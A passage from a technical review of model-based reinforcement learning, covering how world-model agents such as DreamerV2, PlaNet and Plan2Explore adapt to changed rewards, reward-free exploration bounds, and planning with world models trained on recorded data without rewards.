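Neither agent adapted during the second phase. The researchers tried two versions of each, one that kept its replay buffer and one that emptied it when the reward changed and refilled it with 50 episodes of random actions. They also searched over the main hyperparameters and, where they could, reported the setting that did best in the second phase, so the comparison favoured the agents. Both agents did badly with the old buffer even in the third phase, when they could see the whole environment again. DreamerV2 stayed with the worse target even after much longer training.

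The agents that kept their replay buffers failed because of interference from old data, the third failure mode. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* repeated the experiment and reports that DreamerV2's prediction for T1 was about 2.5 at the end of the second phase.

A reward head trained on squared error predicts roughly the average of the rewards recorded for a state. If a fraction p of the records of T1 hold the old reward of 4 and the rest hold the new reward of 1, the average is 1 + 3p, so a prediction of 2.5 corresponds to an even mix of old and new records. T2 earns 2, so even a perfect planner using this prediction would still choose T1. The prediction falls below 2 only when fewer than a third of the records are old, which takes more than two new visits to T1 for every old one.

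Emptying the buffer led to the fourth failure mode, *catastrophic forgetting*. As the network trained mostly on the zone around T1, its predictions for T2 and the rest of the environment became wrong. This happens because all states share one network, so an update for one state also changes the predictions for others.

Keeping a mix of old and new records in the buffer works only for a while. In a small grid world with 256 states, the 2023 paper found that agents with very large buffers temporarily reached nearly the best return in the second phase. By then, new records of T1 outnumbered the old ones, and some records of T2 remained. As the buffer continued to fill with data from the zone, the records of T2 disappeared and performance fell again.

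Wan and colleagues did get one agent to pass the test. It used a modified version of linear Dyna, an older algorithm that learns a model and trains its value function on the model's predictions. The modified version has mostly separate weights for each part of the environment, so learning about T1 hardly affects the predictions for T2. The agent came close to the best return on Mountain Car, even when half of the actions had random effects. The same algorithm with neural networks failed, even with the best settings the researchers found.

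### Forgetting only near the new data

The 2023 paper addresses the problem with a replay buffer that makes room for a new record by deleting the oldest record of a similar state. New records therefore replace the old rewards at T1 as soon as the agent revisits it, while the records of T2 stay in the buffer.

To decide which states are similar, the agent first moves at random, and a small network learns to give nearby codes to states that are one action apart. The network is then fixed. When a new record arrives, the buffer finds all records whose codes lie within a set distance of the new one's, and deletes the oldest if there are already enough of them.

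With this buffer, Dyna with neural networks came close to the best return on task B on Mountain Car and in the small grid world. On Mountain Car, the buffer stored about 30,000 records, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer, with which the agent did not adapt. The researchers also tried reservoir sampling, a common remedy for forgetting that keeps an even sample of everything the agent has experienced. It failed because the sample still contains the old rewards.

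PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences, so deleting single records would leave gaps. For these agents, the buffer instead keeps the images and actions and blanks out only the old rewards, and the reward head skips the blanks during training. This works because the old transitions are still correct and only the rewards are out of date. Both agents then adapted on the robot arm, where DreamerV2's prediction for T1 was about 1. DreamerV2 also adapted when the targets moved from episode to episode.

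The researchers acknowledge that a random policy has to reach enough of the environment to teach the network which states are similar, and that this is unlikely in a harder task. The arm needs only about 25 actions to reach a target, and they warn that longer tasks might also require changes to how DreamerV2 plans.

### A separate reward head for each region

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) changes the model as well as the buffer. Its agent groups the states it has seen by the reward they earn and gives each group its own reward head. All the groups share one encoder and one dynamics model. In every run the agent found three groups: T1, T2 and everything else.

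After the reward changes, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. A classifier, trained on the rewards seen so far, flags a reward that doesn't fit.
2. The agent finds the group that the state belongs to and clears that group's list of old records.
3. It freezes the encoder, the dynamics model, the decoder and the other reward heads, and trains only the affected reward head on new records.
4. It updates the value function on the model's predictions, with equal numbers of starting states from each group.

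PlaNet, Dreamer and Dyna all adapted with this design, much faster than with the local-forgetting buffer. The design used about as much memory and time as the ordinary agent, whereas a simpler version with three complete models used three times as much. The advantage held in two harder versions of the test, one with noisy rewards and one in which the zone around T1 also became slippery in the second phase.

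In one LoCA experiment, agents switched to new goals while their dynamics model and latent state stayed frozen. A PlaNet agent needed only one new reward head. Of the LoCA results, this one bears most directly on whether the reward can be separated from the rest of the model.

However, the method relies on a convenient reward. The reward has three distinct levels, each belonging to a compact region, so it divides the environment well. A reward that varies smoothly, such as one for running speed, has no obvious groups. Alver and colleagues also assume that the agent explores well before it learns anything else.

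### Tests from 2026

Recent work on adaptation mostly changes the dynamics and keeps the reward fixed. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) adapts DreamerV3 agents to new conditions while they operate. Adapting from a simulated car to a real scale model took about 40,000 steps, and adapting to a single change in the real car took about 10,000. The paper leaves reward changes to future work and suggests teaching the same car to drift on purpose.

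*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) discards most of DreamerV3's old data when the model's errors in predicting the dynamics jump. A change in the reward alone should therefore not trigger the discarding. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies when discarding old data helps or hurts DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 after actuators are damaged or weakened. It starts every variant from the same saved agent, so differences in earlier training cannot affect the comparison. A test of replaced rewards could use the same design.

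Methods for remembering old tasks can make it harder for an agent to adapt to a new reward. *ARROW* (2026) gives a world model in the style of DreamerV3 two buffers, one for recent data and one for a uniform random sample of all data so far. This suits an agent that must still perform its old tasks. But if the reward for the same states has changed, the second buffer would keep supplying the old reward, as reservoir sampling did in the 2023 experiments.

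*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* studies a robot whose inferred reward shifts during training. When the researchers let the reward and value losses train the encoder, as TD-MPC2 does, the latent state collapsed in four of five runs, and the robot's total number of successes fell by more than half. While the latent state was collapsed, the reward could not distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own attempts. An encoder that learns from a changing reward can therefore lose information that any reward would need.

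*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* tested whether a policy can be retrained inside an accurate world model. Only the policy had lost its old skills, and the researchers froze the world model and tried to restore one skill using simulated data. Reinforcement learning in imagination failed in all three runs, whereas training the policy to copy its own successful simulated behaviour worked in all three, with no new environment steps. Three runs are few, but the result suggests that training in imagination may fail to install a new reward in Dreamer. Copying is also harder for a goal the agent has never pursued, because there may be no successful simulated behaviour to copy.

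*Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts pretrained models to a new environment using three episodes of data. The environments in each family it tests differ in one property. In one family, the Go1 robot runs in either of two directions, so one body has two goals. A baseline model pretrained on both directions did poorly, probably because it learned an average that suited neither. PlaNet's six-task agent avoided this problem only because its tasks had different bodies.

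### If the operator supplies the new reward

LoCA is harder than the operator's task in one important respect, because the agent has to discover the change from a few states and infer the rest. If an operator relabels the stored records with the new reward instead, the four failure modes look quite different:

| Failure mode | Where it appeared | If the operator relabels every record |
|---|---|---|
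| Values updated only for visited states | one tabular agent, probably MuZero | remains until the agent recomputes the values of all stored states |
| Model tied to the training policy | tabular agents with multi-step models, probably MuZero in a milder form | remains, because relabelling doesn't change the dynamics model |
| Interference from old data | PlaNet and DreamerV2 with a full buffer | disappears, because no old rewards are left |
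| Forgetting | PlaNet and DreamerV2 with an emptied buffer | mostly disappears, because there is no reason to empty the buffer |

PlaNet should therefore pass easily. Its failures came entirely from interference and forgetting, and Alver and colleagues' version succeeded with one retrained reward head, even though it had to detect the change by itself. DreamerV2 also needs a new value function and policy. It can train them from every state in its buffer, so the values would not stay out of date, but the training in imagination has to succeed. MuZero gains the least, because an operator would have to recompute its stored values and would still have a model that is accurate mainly for the old policy.

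These are predictions, since none of the LoCA experiments gave an agent the new reward for all states. Testing them would require only relabelling the robot arm's buffer with the new reward and running two versions of the agent, one with the dynamics model frozen and one in which it keeps training. The difference between the two versions would show how much information about the old reward the dynamics model contains.

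In other respects, LoCA is easier than replacing a reward in practice. Training on task A starts from points all over the environment, so the buffer already covers the route to T2 when the reward changes. An agent that always starts in one place and has learned to go to T1 might have hardly any records of T2, and relabelling cannot add them. Forgetting could then happen long before the reward changes, as in DreamerV3's Minecraft run.

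The new reward also depends on the same two places as the old one, and only the size of one reward differs. A latent state sufficient for task A already distinguishes T1 from T2, so the test cannot show whether the model has dropped details that matter only to a different task. Testing for the lamp in the MuZero example would require a task B whose reward depends on something that didn't affect the reward in task A.

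A pass-or-fail result also omits differences that matter to an operator. On the grid, Sarsa kept walking to T1 in the second phase and earned 1 each time, more than the two unsuccessful planners earned by wandering back and forth. All three count as non-adaptive, but Sarsa still pursued the old goal competently, while the planners no longer pursued it and had not learned the new one. DreamerV2 with its old buffer resembles Sarsa because its reward head predicts 2.5 for T1 and 2 for T2, which steers a capable agent to T1, the target that the new reward was meant to discourage.

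## Plan2Explore: learning the model before any reward is given

Plan2Explore, which Sekar and colleagues built on Dreamer, avoids the narrow data that training on a single reward produces. It first explores without any task reward, looking for unfamiliar situations, and learns a world model from what it finds. The operator supplies a reward function only afterwards. The world model has PlaNet's design and the policy trains in imagination as Dreamer's does, so the new parts are the exploration method and learning the world model before the reward is given.

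### Exploring where predictions disagree

The agent begins with a few episodes of random actions and then repeats four steps:

1. Train the world model on all the data collected so far.
2. Train five small additional networks, the *ensemble*, on the same data. Each one takes a latent state and an action and predicts the encoder's output for the next image, a list of 1,024 numbers called the embedding.
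3. Train an exploration policy in imagination, using the disagreement between the five predictions as its reward.
4. Run this policy in the environment and add the new episodes to the data.

The disagreement is the variance of the predictions:

$$D(z_t,a_t)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu_k(z_t,a_t)-\bar\mu\big)^2$$

Here z is the latent state, a is the action, μ_k is the prediction of the k-th network, μ̄ is the average prediction, and K is 5. The networks start from different random weights and train on the data in different orders, so their predictions differ where data are scarce. As the agent visits a place and trains on what it saw, the predictions converge and the reward for returning there disappears.

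A simpler exploration reward would be the error of a single prediction, but that fails when the environment is random. Suppose one number in the next embedding is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Early in training, the five networks might predict 0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2, which gives a variance of 0.095. After many visits they all predict about 0.5, because that minimises the squared error, and the variance is close to zero. The squared error stays at 0.25 however often the agent visits, so an agent rewarded for prediction error would keep going back to the same state.

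Sekar and colleagues also derive the formula from information theory. Let w stand for the unknown parameters of the true dynamics and e for the next embedding. The *expected information gain* of an action measures how much its outcome would reveal about w:

$$I(e_{t+1};w\mid z_t,a_t)=H(e_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)-H(e_{t+1}\mid w,z_t,a_t)$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the next embedding. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the true dynamics, such as the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In Plan2Explore, each ensemble member predicts a Gaussian with a fixed variance, so the second term is the same for every action, and maximising the information gain means maximising the first. That term is the entropy of a mixture of five Gaussians, which increases as their centres move apart. It has no closed formula,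 so the agent approximates it with the variance of the centres. The five networks also only crudely represent all the dynamics that fit the data.

Because the policy trains inside the world model, it can seek out places the agent has never seen but expects to be informative. Many earlier methods calculated novelty only after the agent had arrived, by which time the place was no longer new. When Sekar and colleagues limited their agent to planning one step beyond its stored data, it averaged 259 points on eight tasks, compared with 644 for the full agent after the same amount of training.

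### Adding the reward afterwards

Once exploration ends, the operator provides a reward function. The agent uses it to relabel its stored sequences with rewards, fits a reward head, and trains a new policy and value function in imagination. If the operator allows further interaction, the agent repeats these steps with new episodes. It does not use the exploration policy or its value function in this phase.

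In the zero-shot test, Plan2Explore explored for 3.5 million simulator steps (3,500 episodes) and then had to solve Control Suite tasks using only camera images. The comparison agent was a Dreamer that received the task's reward for all 3.5 million steps. Another version of the agent collected its data with random actions. The table shows scores for some of the 20 tasks and the average over all 20. The maximum score is about 1,000, and each score comes from three random seeds.

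| Task | Random data | Plan2Explore | Dreamer with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, swing up | 17 | 793 | 829 |
| Cheetah, run | 1 | 784 | 889 |
| One-legged hopper, hop | 12 | 433 | 337 |
| Finger, turn an object (hard) | 464 | 271 | 436 |
| Reacher (hard) | 4 | 67 | 438 |
| Four-legged robot, walk | 130 | 183 | 921 |
| Average of 20 tasks | 342 | 564 | 695 |

Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's average score without receiving any reward during data collection. Sekar and colleagues write that it almost matches Dreamer, which is fair for the eight tasks they feature, where it reached 91%. On the other twelve it reached 75%, and it fell far short on the four-legged robot and the hard version of Reacher. It beat Dreamer on two tasks, spinning an object with a finger and hopping.

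The choice of exploration reward mattered less than these averages suggest. A version that used the world model's prediction error as its reward averaged 489 and did better than Plan2Explore on eight of the 20 tasks. Three seeds are also too few to tell whether small differences are real.

In the few-shot test, the agents explored for 1,000 episodes and then had up to 150 episodes with the task's reward. Plan2Explore averaged 644 on the eight featured tasks, compared with 700 for a Dreamer with rewards throughout and 155 for the agent with random data. Plan2Explore's zero-shot average on the same tasks was 637 after 3,500 episodes of exploration. So 150 episodes with the task's reward helped about as much as 2,500 more episodes of exploration. If an operator can run some episodes with the new reward, exploring until none are needed is probably wasteful.

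### The cheetah that had learned to run forward

The zero-shot test shows that a model trained without rewards supports new ones, but it does not show that a model trained with a reward would do worse. Sekar and colleagues tested this with a Dreamer agent trained only to make a simulated cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, run forward. They wrote three new reward functions. One increased with backward speed, reaching its maximum of 1 at 10 metres per second. The other two increased with rotation speed, up to 5 radians per second, for flipping forward and backward. Plan2Explore explored with the same body but without any of the four rewards.

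Dreamer ran forward well but did only about as well as random exploration on the new tasks, whereas Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks. The gap on the new tasks was large, but its exact size is unclear because those results appear only as learning curves.

Dreamer's failure could have come from its data, since a cheetah learning to run forward rarely runs backward and has little reason to flip. It could also have come from its latent state, which the forward-running reward had helped shape. Plan2Explore had broader data and a latent state that no task reward had influenced. The experiment changed both at once, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

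The agent trained on random data is a partial control. No task reward influenced its latent state, and it failed about as badly, so poor data are enough to cause a failure of this size. It is still unclear whether a latent state influenced by the old reward would cause a similar failure if the data were good.

The data are probably the main cause. Running backward and running forward both depend on the cheetah's horizontal speed, which Dreamer's latent state has to represent to predict the next images. The old reward gave no incentive to distinguish fast backward movement from slow, but the image loss did. In later experiments with DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues also found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction.

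Training two more agents would settle the question. The first would train its world model on the forward-running data without letting the reward head's errors change the latent state. The second would train on Plan2Explore's data, labelled with the forward-running reward, and let those errors change the latent state. If the first still failed at running backward and the second succeeded, the data alone would be the cause.

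### What a guarantee for every reward costs

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) is a theoretical study of the same two-phase arrangement in environments small enough for exact analysis, with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The agent first collects episodes without any reward. It then receives a reward function with values between 0 and 1 and has to find a good policy without further interaction. A policy is ε-optimal if its average return is within ε of the best possible.

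For each state and step in turn, their algorithm gives the agent a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step. A standard learning method then finds policies that get there as often as possible. The analysis ignores states that are almost unreachable whatever the agent does, because they hardly affect any policy's return. Finally, the agent runs a random mixture of all the policies it has found, counts how often each action led to each next state, and plans with the resulting table. If the agent collects enough episodes, the policies it computes are, with high probability, close to optimal for all possible reward functions at once, including one that an adversary designs after seeing the data.

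This guarantee requires about S times as much data as learning a single known reward. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 equally likely outcomes, and the agent tries it 1,000 times. If the reward is fixed beforehand, at 1 for half of the outcomes and 0 for the rest, the agent's estimate of the average reward will typically be off by about 0.016. If someone instead chooses the reward after seeing the data, and gives 1 to exactly those outcomes that came up more than the expected 10 times, the agent will overestimate the average reward by about 0.12. Reducing this error to 0.016 takes more than 60,000 tries, because the agent has to learn 100 probabilities accurately instead of one average.

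No operator is likely to design such a reward, but a guarantee for every reward has to cover it. If the possible rewards are a fixed list, the agent needs much less data, because random errors in the data are unlikely to be the kind that mislead it about one of them. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a list whose length is at most polynomial in S, A and H requires about as much data as a single known reward. This holds even if the agent sees the list only after exploring, but only when ε is very small. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) relaxed that condition. It also proved that the factor of S for arbitrary rewards is unavoidable when the dynamics can differ from step to step. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) studied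 an agent that knows M reward functions in advance and can use them to guide its exploration.

These are the best results, leaving out constants and most logarithms:

| Rewards the agent must handle | Episodes needed | Compared with one known reward |
|---|---|---|
| One, known in advance | SAH³/ε² | 1 |
| M, known in advance | SAH³ log M/ε² | log M |
| A moderately long fixed list, revealed afterwards | SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε | about 1 if ε is very small |
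| Any reward at all | S²AH³/ε² | S |

The third row is less favorable than it looks. In an environment with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, with ε set to 1 (1% of the highest possible return), learning for one known reward takes on the order of 10¹⁰ episodes, and a guarantee for every reward takes 10¹³. The second term in the third row is 10¹⁵, so an agent would do better to prepare for every reward. That term is smaller than the first only when ε is below 1/(SH), which is 0.00001 here. For Li and colleagues' algorithm, ε must be below about 10⁻¹⁸.

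Chen and Zhang's algorithm has no such condition. In each learning episode, it samples one of the M rewards, pursues it, and uses the data to improve a single model of the dynamics that all the rewards share. It also runs each of these policies eight more times to check its value estimates, but does not use those episodes to update the model. It then samples more often from the rewards whose policies are still most uncertain. With 100 rewards, log M is about 4.6. An operator who can list the goals that an agent might later need can therefore prepare it for all of them with little more data than one goal requires, while goals that nobody anticipated require much more.

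These bounds describe worst cases in environments with a finite number of states. Plan2Explore controlled robots with continuous movements after a few thousand episodes, though without any guarantee. The bounds are therefore useful for seeing how the amount of exploration needed grows, but not for deciding how many episodes to run.

### From counted states to learned models

Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, connect the theory to agents like Plan2Explore. They consider an agent that finds the best policy inside its world model and then uses it in the real environment. Its regret, the return it loses compared with the truly best policy, satisfies the following for every reward function:

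$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{expl}}}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\hat T,T)\big]$$

T is the true latent dynamics and T̂ is the learned version. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that T and T̂ assign to any event. The average is over the states and actions that π_expl, the policy that seeks out the largest errors, visits inside the model. The right-hand side does not contain the reward, so an agent that trains its model where the model is worst reduces the possible loss for all rewards together. Plan2Explore uses disagreement to try to estimate where the model is worst.

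The bound is very loose. At γ = 0.99, its leading factor is 39,600 and the highest possible return is 100, so the bound gives no information unless the average error is below about 0.25%. It also assumes that the latent state contains everything any reward could depend on. The four-state model in the MuZero example breaks this assumption because it has no code for the lamp.

Rigter and colleagues use the bound to train one world model on many variants of an environment. Their algorithm, WAKER, estimates the model's error in each variant and collects more data where the error is largest. In image-based control tasks, it outperformed several baselines and generalised better to variants outside the training range. WAKER only chooses which variants to explore, so it works with any exploration policy, including random actions.

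### Which parts to keep when the reward changes

Plan2Explore is rewarded for finding disagreement until the operator supplies a task, so switching to the task's reward replaces an existing one. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) tested which parts of the agent are worth keeping after the switch.

The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark gives an agent 2 million frames without rewards and then 100,000 frames with a task's reward. Its 12 tasks use three bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm called Jaco. The scores below are percentages of the score an agent reached after training on the task itself for 2 million frames.

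| Agent | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| DreamerV2, no exploration phase | 28 |
| Best earlier method, no world model | 39 |
| Plan2Explore | 77 |
| Plan2Explore, keeping only the useful parts | 83 |
| The same, with added search | 89 |
| The same, with a different exploration reward | 94 |

Rajeswar and colleagues say the earlier method's result was weak because every part of an agent without a world model depends on the reward it maximises, and the reward during exploration has little to do with the later task. To test this in agents with a world model, they copied different combinations of the explored agent's parts into a new agent and trained it on the task. They did this with Plan2Explore's exploration method and several others.

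Keeping the world model gave the largest gain. Keeping the value function consistently made the results worse, because it estimated the exploration reward, which differs from the task's reward in both scale and meaning. The effect of keeping the old policy depended on the task. It helped the walker slightly and the four-legged robot a great deal. In these two tasks, almost every movement earns some reward, so an energetic policy is a good start. It harmed the robot arm, which earns a reward only near a target. The corridor and TD-MPC2 examples suggest the same roles for these parts, but in this experiment the reward really changed. However, the agents kept training their world models on new data, so the experiment does not show that a frozen model would have been good enough.

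In a separate test that came closer to replacing the reward in PlaNet, Rajeswar and colleagues trained a reward head on Plan2Explore's exploration data, without letting its errors change the latent state. They then planned 15 steps ahead with the model learned during exploration and this reward head, but no policy or value function. The planner did better overall than a Dreamer agent trained from scratch for 100,000 frames, but it was generally weak. It did much better after the model had trained on 100,000 frames of the task.

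They measured how much this extra training changed the model's predictions along the best trajectories for each task. The more the predictions changed, the worse the zero-shot planner did relative to the planner with the later model (a correlation of −0.62). This suggests that even after 2 million frames of exploration, the model was inaccurate in the places the tasks required, and that this was part of the zero-shot planner's weakness. However, even with the later model, the planner did worse than a trained policy, particularly on the four-legged robot.

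Starting the task phase with a reward head hardly changed the agent's results on the walker and the four-legged robot. It improved them on the robot arm, because an agent without a reward head has to find the target before it can learn that the target is rewarded. An operator who installs a known reward avoids that search, provided the stored data include the target.

### Exploring what no task needs

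Plan2Explore has to explore everything it cannot yet predict, and most of that may be useless for the task that follows. In the zero-shot tests, random data gave better results than Plan2Explore's data on four tasks, including both versions of turning an object with a finger. Rajeswar and colleagues found something similar with the robot arm. After watching the agents, they believe that exploration policies often move the arm far from its starting position, while the targets are usually closer to that position. Keeping the exploration policy did more harm when they made the rewarded area smaller.

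The four-legged robot shows the opposite problem, too little coverage. It can move in so many ways that walking is a small part of what the agent could explore, and Plan2Explore's zero-shot score for walking was a fifth of Dreamer's. On the benchmark, Rajeswar and colleagues' agents generally improved as exploration grew from 2 million to 4 million frames, and most held steady or improved slightly up to 5 million.

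The encoder also affects what counts as unfamiliar. Plan2Explore would probably press the switch in the lamp example, because the ensemble could not at first predict the next image. But if the lamp were too small to change the embedding much, pressing the switch would produce almost no disagreement. The agent would then collect little data about the lamp, and its latent state might not represent the lamp at all.

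These problems get worse as the environment grows. The factor of S in the theory is harmless in a corridor with nine cells, but a camera image has far too many possible values to count. Theorists therefore look for structure that lets an agent generalise from the states it has seen. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) discusses an earlier proof that reward-free exploration can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of the episode, even when the best value function is a weighted sum of known features. The paper considers this result too conservative for narrower classes of environment, and proposes an exploration algorithm for environments in which the dynamics themselves have a linear structure.

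*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) describes a disagreement about how accurate a learned model could become. According to the "big world hypothesis", the world will always be too large and complex to model accurately, while others expect deep networks to keep converging toward a shared statistical model of reality. If the big world hypothesis is right, an agent that explores without a reward must leave something out of its model. Chen and Zhang's result suggests choosing what to leave out by giving the agent a list of plausible goals before it explores, but the agent may still be unprepared for a goal that is not on the list.

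## Planning with models trained on recorded data without rewards

Plan2Explore collects its own experience, so it needs an environment where the agent can safely try unfamiliar things for thousands of episodes. Robotics laboratories more often have existing recordings of images and actions, without rewards. Since 2024, several research groups have trained world models on such recordings and planned directly with those models. Most of these agents have no reward head, value function or policy, and their latent states were learned without rewards, so an old goal can influence them only through the data.

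Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. They compared their planner, PLDM (planning with a latent dynamics model), with five methods that learn a policy without a model, using 23 datasets of varying quality from two simulated navigation tasks.

### Keeping the codes informative without a reward

PLDM has an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns the first image of a recorded sequence into a code, the predictor works out the later codes from the recorded actions, and the main loss compares them with the codes of the images that actually followed:

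$$\hat z_0=\mathrm{enc}(o_0),\qquad \hat z_t=f(\hat z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{sim}}=\sum_t\|\hat z_t-\mathrm{enc}(o_t)\|^2$$

Like TD-MPC2's prediction loss, this one is zero if the encoder gives every image the same code, a failure that researchers call collapse. PLDM has no reward or value loss to prevent it, so Sobal and colleagues add four terms that make a constant code costly:

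| Term | What it penalises | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | a code dimension that hardly varies across a batch | one code for all images |
| Covariance | dimensions that vary together | many copies of one useful number |
| Variance over time | a dimension that hardly varies within a sequence | codes that record only the fixed background |
| Inverse dynamics | errors in guessing the action from two successive codes | codes that omit the effects of actions |

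The third term matters when the recordings come from different mazes. A code that contained only the maze's layout would vary across the batch and be easy to predict, because the layout never changes during a sequence, but it would omit the agent's position. A fifth term favours codes that change smoothly from step to step. It needs a modest weight, because a constant code would satisfy this term perfectly.

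The inverse dynamics term would help with the lamp in the MuZero example. At either end of the row, stepping into the wall and pressing the switch both leave the agent in place, and only the lamp shows which action it took. The term therefore trains the encoder to represent the lamp there. This effect is weaker in the middle of the row, where pressing the switch is the only action that leaves the agent in place. The term also does not train the encoder to represent details that the agent's actions never affect, such as the movements of another vehicle, although a new reward may depend on them.

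### A goal as a target state

The goal enters only when PLDM plans. The operator supplies an image of the desired state, the encoder turns it into a code z_g, and the planner searches for the actions that minimise

$$\text{cost}=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\|z_g-\hat z_t\|$$

To change the goal, the operator encodes another image. To change the kind of task, the operator edits the formula. Neither requires any training.

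The distance to z_g serves as a terminal value, because the planner can use it to judge whether a simulation is getting closer to the goal even if the horizon is too short to reach it. Unlike TD-MPC2's value function, it is not tied to one reward. But it can mislead the planner. Suppose an agent that moves up to 2.45 pixels per step stands against a wall, its goal is 5 pixels away on the other side, and the only door is 20 pixels along the wall. The route through the door takes 17 steps and at first leads away from the goal. If distances between codes matched distances in the picture, staying put would cost 5 per step, and the detour would cost about 179 in total. The planner would choose the detour only with a horizon of at least 36 steps. If it scored only the final state, a horizon of 15 would be enough.

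A better distance would count the steps needed to get from one state to another. HILP, one of the five rival methods, learns codes whose distances have this property, then learns a policy that can move in any direction among them. Some planners now use the same idea. According to *VJEPA* (2026), value-guided planning shapes the latent space so that distances approximate how hard it is to get from one state to another.

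### PLDM against methods that learn a policy

Four of the competing methods learn a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the target state as an input. For training, they use later states in a recorded sequence as the goals for earlier ones. HILP, a zero-shot method, can also handle tasks other than reaching a target state.

In the first task, an agent must cross from one room to another through a door within 200 steps. The data contain 3 million recorded steps. In one version about 35% of the sequences pass through the door, and in the other none do. These are the success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds:

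| Method | Good data | No sequence through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned imitation (GCBC) | 86.0 | 8.4 |
| Contrastive learning (CRL) | 89.3 | 14.7 |
| Goal-conditioned Q-learning (GCIQL) | 93.6 | 22.0 |
| Two-level policy (HIQL) | 96.4 | 26.3 |
| HILP | 100 | 100 |
| PLDM | 79.6 | 34.4 |

PLDM did worst with good data. Sobal and colleagues suggest that a dynamics model gains less than a policy does from skilled behaviour in the recordings. When the recordings contained no door crossings, PLDM came second, but its lead over HIQL was within the variation between seeds. HILP's perfect score there suggests that its step-counting codes solve the problem the wall creates.

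With only a few thousand recorded steps, PLDM succeeded nearly half the time, more than any other method. It also worked when trained on sequences of 16 steps, although the hardest crossings take about 90, and on recordings of purely random movement, in which the agent mostly stays near its starting point. The goal-conditioned methods failed in both cases, probably because distant goals never appear in their training examples. PLDM's predictor only needs to learn what each single step does.

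Sobal and colleagues tested PLDM on a new task without retraining any model. They put the agent in a room with a pursuer and reversed the sign of PLDM's cost, so that the planner moved the agent away from the pursuer's state. PLDM escaped more often than HILP, whose movement direction they also reversed, and kept a greater distance from the pursuer. The goal-conditioned methods could not attempt the task because their policies can only approach a state. The test replaced the goal in a frozen model, although both goals depend on the same distance measure.

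The methods differed most in new mazes. The researchers trained each method on a million steps of random movement, spread over 5 to 40 layouts, and tested it on unseen layouts. PLDM succeeded reliably after training on only five, while the other methods failed more as the test mazes differed more from the training ones. On a single fixed maze, all six had succeeded at least 97% of the time. A predictor can probably reuse the local rule that walls block movement, whereas a policy has to learn whole routes, which don't work in a new layout.

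Search makes PLDM slower, taking 13.4 seconds to compute a 200-step episode compared with 0.12 seconds for GCIQL. Sobal and colleagues warn that both environments are simple and the agent is just a moving point, so the results may not carry over to physical robots.

### Encoders trained elsewhere

In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) use DINOv2, a network already trained on a large collection of images, as a frozen encoder and train only a predictor for its codes. Because the encoder doesn't change, its codes cannot collapse to a constant. The researchers argue that an encoder trained on general images is more likely to capture what a new task needs.

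DINO-WM plans with the cross-entropy method and scores only the final simulated state, by its distance from the goal image's code. The tests covered six simulated environments, including mazes, pushing a T-shaped block (Push-T) and shaping a rope. On the hardest tasks, DINO-WM improved on earlier models' success rate by 45% on average. Also training the predictor on an image decoder's errors made the results worse. Dreamer needs a decoder because it learns its codes from scratch, while DINO-WM uses the rich codes DINOv2 had already learned.

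*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the same design to a real robot arm. Its billion-parameter encoder learned from video by predicting missing parts. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The recordings included both failed and successful attempts, with no labels for the task or its outcome.

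The team then used the planner in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. Given an image of the goal, it moved the gripper to within 4 centimetres of the right place in all three reaching tests. The team limited each action to about 13 centimetres to keep the predictor's inputs close to its training data. Picking up an object and placing it elsewhere required three goal images. The planner used an image of the object in the gripper for the first 4 steps, one of the object near its destination for the next 10, and the final image for the last 4. The operator therefore supplied the plan's main stages, as Hafner and colleagues did with Dreamer 4's list of instructions.

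Recent work still uses this design. *UniJEPA* (2026), for example, freezes its encoder, trains a predictor on recorded actions and plans toward the encoding of a goal image.

### What a target state cannot express

A request to reach a state is a very restricted kind of reward function, which gives 1 to that state and 0 to every other. The lamp environment has eight states, so an operator can mark each state as rewarded or not in 256 ways, and only eight of these reward exactly one state. The goal "the lamp is on, wherever the agent stands" rewards four states, so a single goal state can't express it. If the operator gives an image of a lit lamp as the goal, the image also shows the agent somewhere, so the planner would try to match that position too.

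Other goals, such as running as fast as possible or finishing a job while using little energy, have no final image. A trade-off between speed and safety needs a number for each outcome, which one image cannot supply. The reversed cost in the pursuit task goes slightly beyond reaching a state, but it still measures only the distance between two states.

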